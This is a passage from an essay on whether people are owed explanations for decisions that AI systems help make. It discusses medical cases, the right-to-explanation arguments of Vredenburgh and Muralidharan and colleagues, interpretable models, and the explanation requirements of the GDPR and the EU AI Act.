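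The same summary reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects to such tools practising medicine autonomously. Acne cream is still a sensible place to try this, because most mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, and the AI must pass a case to a doctor if it can't confidently choose a treatment. The app costs $4.99 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit, so some patients might otherwise go untreated. These reasons would not justify using the same three stages for chemotherapy, where one mistake could kill a patient before anyone reviewed it.

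### Decisions that the argument covers

If all four premises hold, a hospital doesn't wrong a patient merely by using a system that nobody understands. Its doctors have good grounds for believing the output, and the patient is better off than under the alternatives. So a system can lack all three of Lipton's levels and still be acceptable for some decisions. But the hospital must also use the system only for what it has tested, tell patients about it, and leave choices about risks and values to people.

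The argument works best when there are many similar cases, people agree on what counts as a good result, and mistakes become apparent later. It is weaker for decisions that prevent anyone from learning whether they were mistakes.

| Decision | Would later results reveal a mistake? |
|---|---|
| Choosing an acne cream | Usually, within weeks or months |
| Diagnosing an illness from a scan | Often, through further tests or the course of the illness |
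| Sending a pneumonia patient home | Partly, since he may get worse, but nobody sees how he would have done in hospital |
| Refusing a loan | No, since the applicant never has the chance to repay it |
| Discarding an embryo | No |
| Withdrawing life support | No, since the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction |

An experiment can sometimes supply the missing evidence. For example, a bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its system rejects and see how many repay. But a hospital could not ethically withdraw life support from randomly chosen patients. Nobody can directly test how often the system is wrong about such a decision, so the hospital can't appeal to proven reliability and needs other grounds for trusting the prediction.

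The argument also assumes that people mainly want a correct result. A loan applicant might accept that the bank's system is more accurate than any loan officer and still say that the bank owes her the reasons for its decision.

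## The argument that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

The loan applicant's complaint has a counterpart in medicine. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to live to see her granddaughter, due in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but an algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. Bob can't tell her why the algorithm recommends this. He follows the recommendation anyway, because studies have shown that the algorithm's advice leads to better results on average than doctors' own judgement.

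A quality-adjusted life-year is a year in full health, and a year at half that quality counts as half. Suppose, using invented figures, that chemotherapy would give Alice seven months at 30% of full quality and palliative care would give her three months at 80%. Chemotherapy then comes to 2.1 quality-adjusted months and palliative care to 2.4. Palliative care is therefore the correct answer to the question the developers set, but if Alice chose it she would die three months before the birth.

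Every prediction in this example is right, so a more accurate model would give Alice the same advice. Her complaint is about the goal, because nobody asked her whether she would accept more discomfort in return for more time.

Bob can't solve the problem by ignoring the algorithm whenever its goal differs from his patient's. Perhaps chemotherapy scored badly because patients like Alice rarely survive six months even with it, or because it would cause her more pain than she could bear. In either case, palliative care might be the better choice by her own standards. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that Bob can't tell which of these reasons applies, even if he knows exactly what the developers trained the algorithm to maximise.

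### Autonomy and the fit between a treatment and a patient's values

Muralidharan and colleagues base a duty to give reasons partly on patients' autonomy, their right to direct their own lives. Their argument has three premises:

1. The right treatment depends on the patient's values as well as on the medical facts.
2. The patient is entitled to understand why a treatment fits her values, and not just to be told that it does.
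3. A doctor who passes on a black box's recommendation can't give her this understanding.

The first premise is hard to deny. Muralidharan and colleagues describe two patients, Hal and Sal, who each have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give them six more months but cause a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing in particular to wait for, while Sal wants to be there when her daughter gives birth in six months. Chemotherapy would therefore make Hal's life worse and Sal's better.

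They support the second premise with the example of a doctor who says, in effect, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years, and this is the best option for you." They find his behaviour authoritarian even though he is right and the patient has good grounds for believing him. But the doctor gives no reasons and also seems to be making the decision himself. If he made it clear that the choice was the patient's and offered to explain, she would still be exercising her autonomy if she preferred to take his word. The premise is more convincing as a right to reasons that patients may decline.

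Whether the third premise holds depends on what the black box is for. If it only estimated survival and side effects, Alice could still weigh them herself. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that hospitals already use systems that go further, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". That is true, but it doesn't show that a hospital has to buy such a system.

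### Whether transparency would help Alice

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation may not help a patient decide. In their example, Hal's hospital uses a tool that accurately shows that a black box recommended palliative care for him mainly because he plays badminton. In the training data, playing badminton happened to correlate with cases in which palliative care was the better choice. Hal now knows how the model reached its output, but not whether palliative care is right for him, and he might reject good advice because the reason sounds absurd.

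A justification would help Hal more. Someone could tell him that chemotherapy causes nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would accept this for six more months. Hal, who loves food, agrees. These are good reasons even though they were not part of the model's calculation. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that transparency is neither necessary for justification nor always sufficient.

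They propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, in which a second model writes one or more arguments for the first model's recommendation and states the values each argument assumes. They prefer this to asking patients to enter all their values in advance, because no practical form could cover every relevant event, such as the birth of a grandchild, and people's wishes change. For Alice, the second model might write that chemotherapy would add only six months to her life and moderately reduce its quality. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice wants exactly those six months, so she chooses chemotherapy.

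A system designed to argue for its recommendations may also produce a plausible argument for a bad one. Bob can check whether chemotherapy causes mouth sores, but he may be unable to check the claim that it would add only six months to Alice's life. Muralidharan and colleagues assume that the system is reliable on the facts. Without that assumption, the badminton explanation matters a good deal, because it suggests that the model may fail for patients in another hospital. The developers need to hear that explanation, though Hal may not.

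None of Lipton's three levels would resolve Alice's complaint. Even if she could work through the whole calculation, understood each part and knew how training had set the weights, the model would still maximise the wrong thing for her. A readable model might make this easier to notice. She needs an account of what each treatment would probably do, and a doctor who will act on her choice.

### The ability to contest and correct a decision

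Reasons also matter to people when someone else has already made the decision about them. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its teachers, and officials used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't avoid.

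Vredenburgh bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", a group of three abilities that people need when an institution has power over them.

| Ability | What a person does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Has a say in what the rules are | The rules and the main reasons for them |
| Agency | Changes her behaviour to meet the rules | The rules and what generally leads to the result she wants |
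| Accountability | Challenges a mistake or unfair treatment | The rules and why it was appropriate to apply them |

The argument is that people have a strong interest in these abilities, that they can't exercise them without explanations, and that institutions can provide explanations without too great a burden. The last two claims need the most defence.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer an objection to the second step, that evidence of unfairness is enough. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would probably not have known they had grounds to complain.

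This is a good reason to think evidence alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that Behm himself had to understand the test. Someone had to understand what was wrong with it and act for him. Vredenburgh accepts much of this and proposes that institutions provide free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare. After officials in Indiana automated welfare decisions, people who received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

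The third step concerns the burden on institutions. Vredenburgh doesn't ask them to trace every decision, because a general description of the rules is often enough. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare fraud spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the other 13. The system would assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, so it would look as if she hid $13,000 of income while claiming. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake without knowing how officials handled her case.

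Applying that rule takes one division. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests explaining decisions with a simpler model fitted to approximate it. If the simpler model gives the same answer as a bank's network for 950 of 1,000 loan applicants, the other 50 will get an explanation that doesn't match their result. An applicant who pays off enough debt to be approved under the simpler model may still be rejected by the network.

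Vredenburgh recognises this problem and makes the duty depend on the stakes. If an institution imposes serious harm or decides on something people are entitled to, it should not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided everyone is equally well placed to use it.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to MINT Lab, a philosophy research group they are affiliated with, they accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes, but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their objection has some force where another remedy works better. A rejected loan applicant might gain more from trying a second bank that uses a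 different system than from learning the first bank's reasons. Vredenburgh also warns that explanations are useless without a way to appeal. But an appeal is of little use to people who don't know they have grounds for one, so explanations and appeals work best together.

A simulatable model would give people the rules but not the reasons for them. Vredenburgh mentions employers who use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. An applicant could calculate her own score correctly without learning that the employer treats it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. Knowing how the score is calculated also wouldn't tell her how to become a better borrower, since, as Lipton noted, people can raise their scores in ways that don't make them more likely to repay. For that, she would need to know what generally helps people repay their loans.

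### Contesting a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm apply a similar idea to medicine in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*. They argue that patients have a right to contest medical decisions made with AI, which should determine how transparent the systems must be. They derive 14 information requirements from this right. Their earlier paper, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), grouped such requirements under the system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and the staff.

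A hospital can disclose nearly all of this, even if it uses a large neural network. But this information mostly gives a patient general grounds for doubt. If he learns that the developers tested the system on very few people his age, he has a reason to question his diagnosis, but not a reason to think it is wrong. To find out whether it is, he needs another test or another doctor.

Besides rights to information, Holm (2024) lists a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI involvement. These two rights require more of a hospital than disclosure does, because the hospital needs doctors who can work without the model, but they help a misdiagnosed patient more than access to the model's weights would.

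### The legitimacy of power

A third argument is about what gives institutions the right to exercise power. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people in general must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible. Officials owe this duty to the public as a whole, rather than to an individual like Alice, so they would still have it if everyone affected by a decision declined to hear the reasons.

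Whether legitimacy requires a transparent model depends on what the public has to know. A health service could announce that it allocates treatment to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, explain why, publish test results and let patients appeal. People could then debate the goal and vote against the politicians who chose it, even if nobody could follow the calculations. If that is enough, legitimacy requires disclosure and recourse, but none of the three levels of transparency.

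This is not enough for rules that people have to obey. Vredenburgh notes that punishment is commonly thought legitimate only if people could have avoided it by following the rules. Suppose a tax office fined people whenever a neural network classified their returns as dishonest. Even if the office published the network's goal and an excellent accuracy record, honest taxpayers would not know how to avoid a fine. The office needs a rule that people can apply to their own behaviour in advance, which comes close to simulatability. It could still use the network to choose which returns to inspect, as long as inspectors applied the published rule.

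The same reasoning is weaker in a hospital. A patient with pneumonia doesn't have to adjust his behaviour to qualify for a bed. But he has an interest in knowing that the hospital admits people on medical grounds, and in being able to ask for another assessment if it sends him home.

### Reasons withheld and reasons nobody has

The IMPACT model was opaque because it was both complex and proprietary, and these two causes raise different moral questions. A company may know why its system rejected someone and withhold the reason. The usual defence is that disclosure would help competitors or let people manipulate the system. These concerns may justify keeping a formula from the public, but they hardly justify keeping it from a court or an independent expert who has agreed to confidentiality.

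If the system is too complex for anyone to understand, the institution using it can't give reasons for its results. That inability doesn't excuse it from a duty to give reasons, because it could have chosen a system whose results it could explain. If it owes people reasons, it shouldn't put itself in a position where it can't provide them. Whether the choice of an opaque system can still be justified depends on how large the system's benefits are and whether the institution can justify its decisions in some other way.

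A company may also keep its scoring method secret by claiming that nobody could explain the score, when the score is a weighted sum of ten inputs. The rejected applicant can't check this claim, but an outside expert with access to the model can do so quickly.

### Giving up some accuracy for a model doctors can read

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends readable models for a different reason. Alex John London had called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die from the extra mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal, because patients benefit only if doctors use a system well, and doctors may make better use of a system they understand.

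An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 100 patients, doctors alone diagnose 80 correctly, a readable model 88 and a black box 92. Suppose doctors follow the readable model for 90% of patients but the black box for only half, and can't tell in advance when either model is wrong. They will get about 87 diagnoses right with the readable model (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80) and 86 with the black box (0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 80).

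Hatherley and colleagues support the assumption about doctors' behaviour with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is more common among experts and when people consider the algorithm opaque. The paper also cites a study in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. These pathologists cared less about the system's accuracy when using it for that purpose.

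Some evidence weakens the case for interpretability. In the experiments on apartment prices, researchers did not detect that people followed a clear model more closely than a black box. Hatherley and colleagues mention research with citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to favour interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

Hatherley and colleagues' argument is about patients' health, so a trial could settle it in a particular case. If patients did better with the black box, the argument would support using it. They accept this, and don't want to ban opaque systems. Alice's complaint is different because a trial of average results couldn't resolve it.

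### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Several philosophers accept that people are owed reasons but deny that this requires transparent AI. Scott Robbins has argued that a decision may need explaining, but not the system that contributed to it. Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on what is at stake. For example, a hospital owes the 70-year-old's daughter an explanation of why it sent him home, but it doesn't owe anyone an explanation of how software sharpened an X-ray.

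Robbins adds that people can't judge whether an explanation is acceptable unless they already know which considerations should count. But if they know that, Robbins suggests, they could write the rules themselves and wouldn't need machine learning. This goes too far, because a bank may know that income and debt are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan without knowing how much weight each should have. Training can supply the weights, and if the model is readable, people can check that it uses no other grounds.

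Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argue that medical AI needs an institutional explanation, an account of why staff should rely on a system in a particular setting. The explanation covers the system's built-in assumptions, how developers tested it and who checks it for bias and failure. This would tell a doctor why her hospital trusts the system, but Alice could accept all of it and still ask why palliative care was right for her. An institution has to give reasons for its decisions as well as for its choice of tools.

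Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is often the wrong target. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or having good grounds for a belief, and there may be more direct ways to achieve these aims. A bank worried about discrimination can compare its results for different groups and examine its training data.

This fits Alice's case and most of the examples of contested decisions, in which people need justification and recourse more than they need to see inside the model. It works less well for faults that nobody has thought to look for, such as the asthma problem, which researchers found only because they could read the rules. Developers therefore have a reason to want transparency regardless of what patients are owed.

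### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them, including the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

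In that case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she should receive, among other things, the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check the result.

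The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

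This ruling requires none of the three levels. A bank could change the debt figure in an application, run a black box again, and tell the applicant that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been €2,000 lower. Publishing a simulatable model might not be enough, since many applicants couldn't make sense of the formula. But the words "actually applied" seem to require that an explanation be faithful. The Court would probably not accept a good argument for the decision that had nothing to do with how the system reached it, like those in Muralidharan and colleagues' proposal.

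The ruling also treats secrecy separately from complexity. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human may have helped make. In the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), it applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation concerns the decision,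 as Robbins recommended, so Article 86 doesn't require any of the three levels of transparency either. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. So the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

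It will also leave out much of medicine. It covers systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring and hiring, while AI in medical devices falls under Annex I, as Secure Privacy explains. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital that used the pneumonia formula in its emergency department might have to tell the 70-year-old what part the formula played in sending him home, though it would not have to show him the formula itself.
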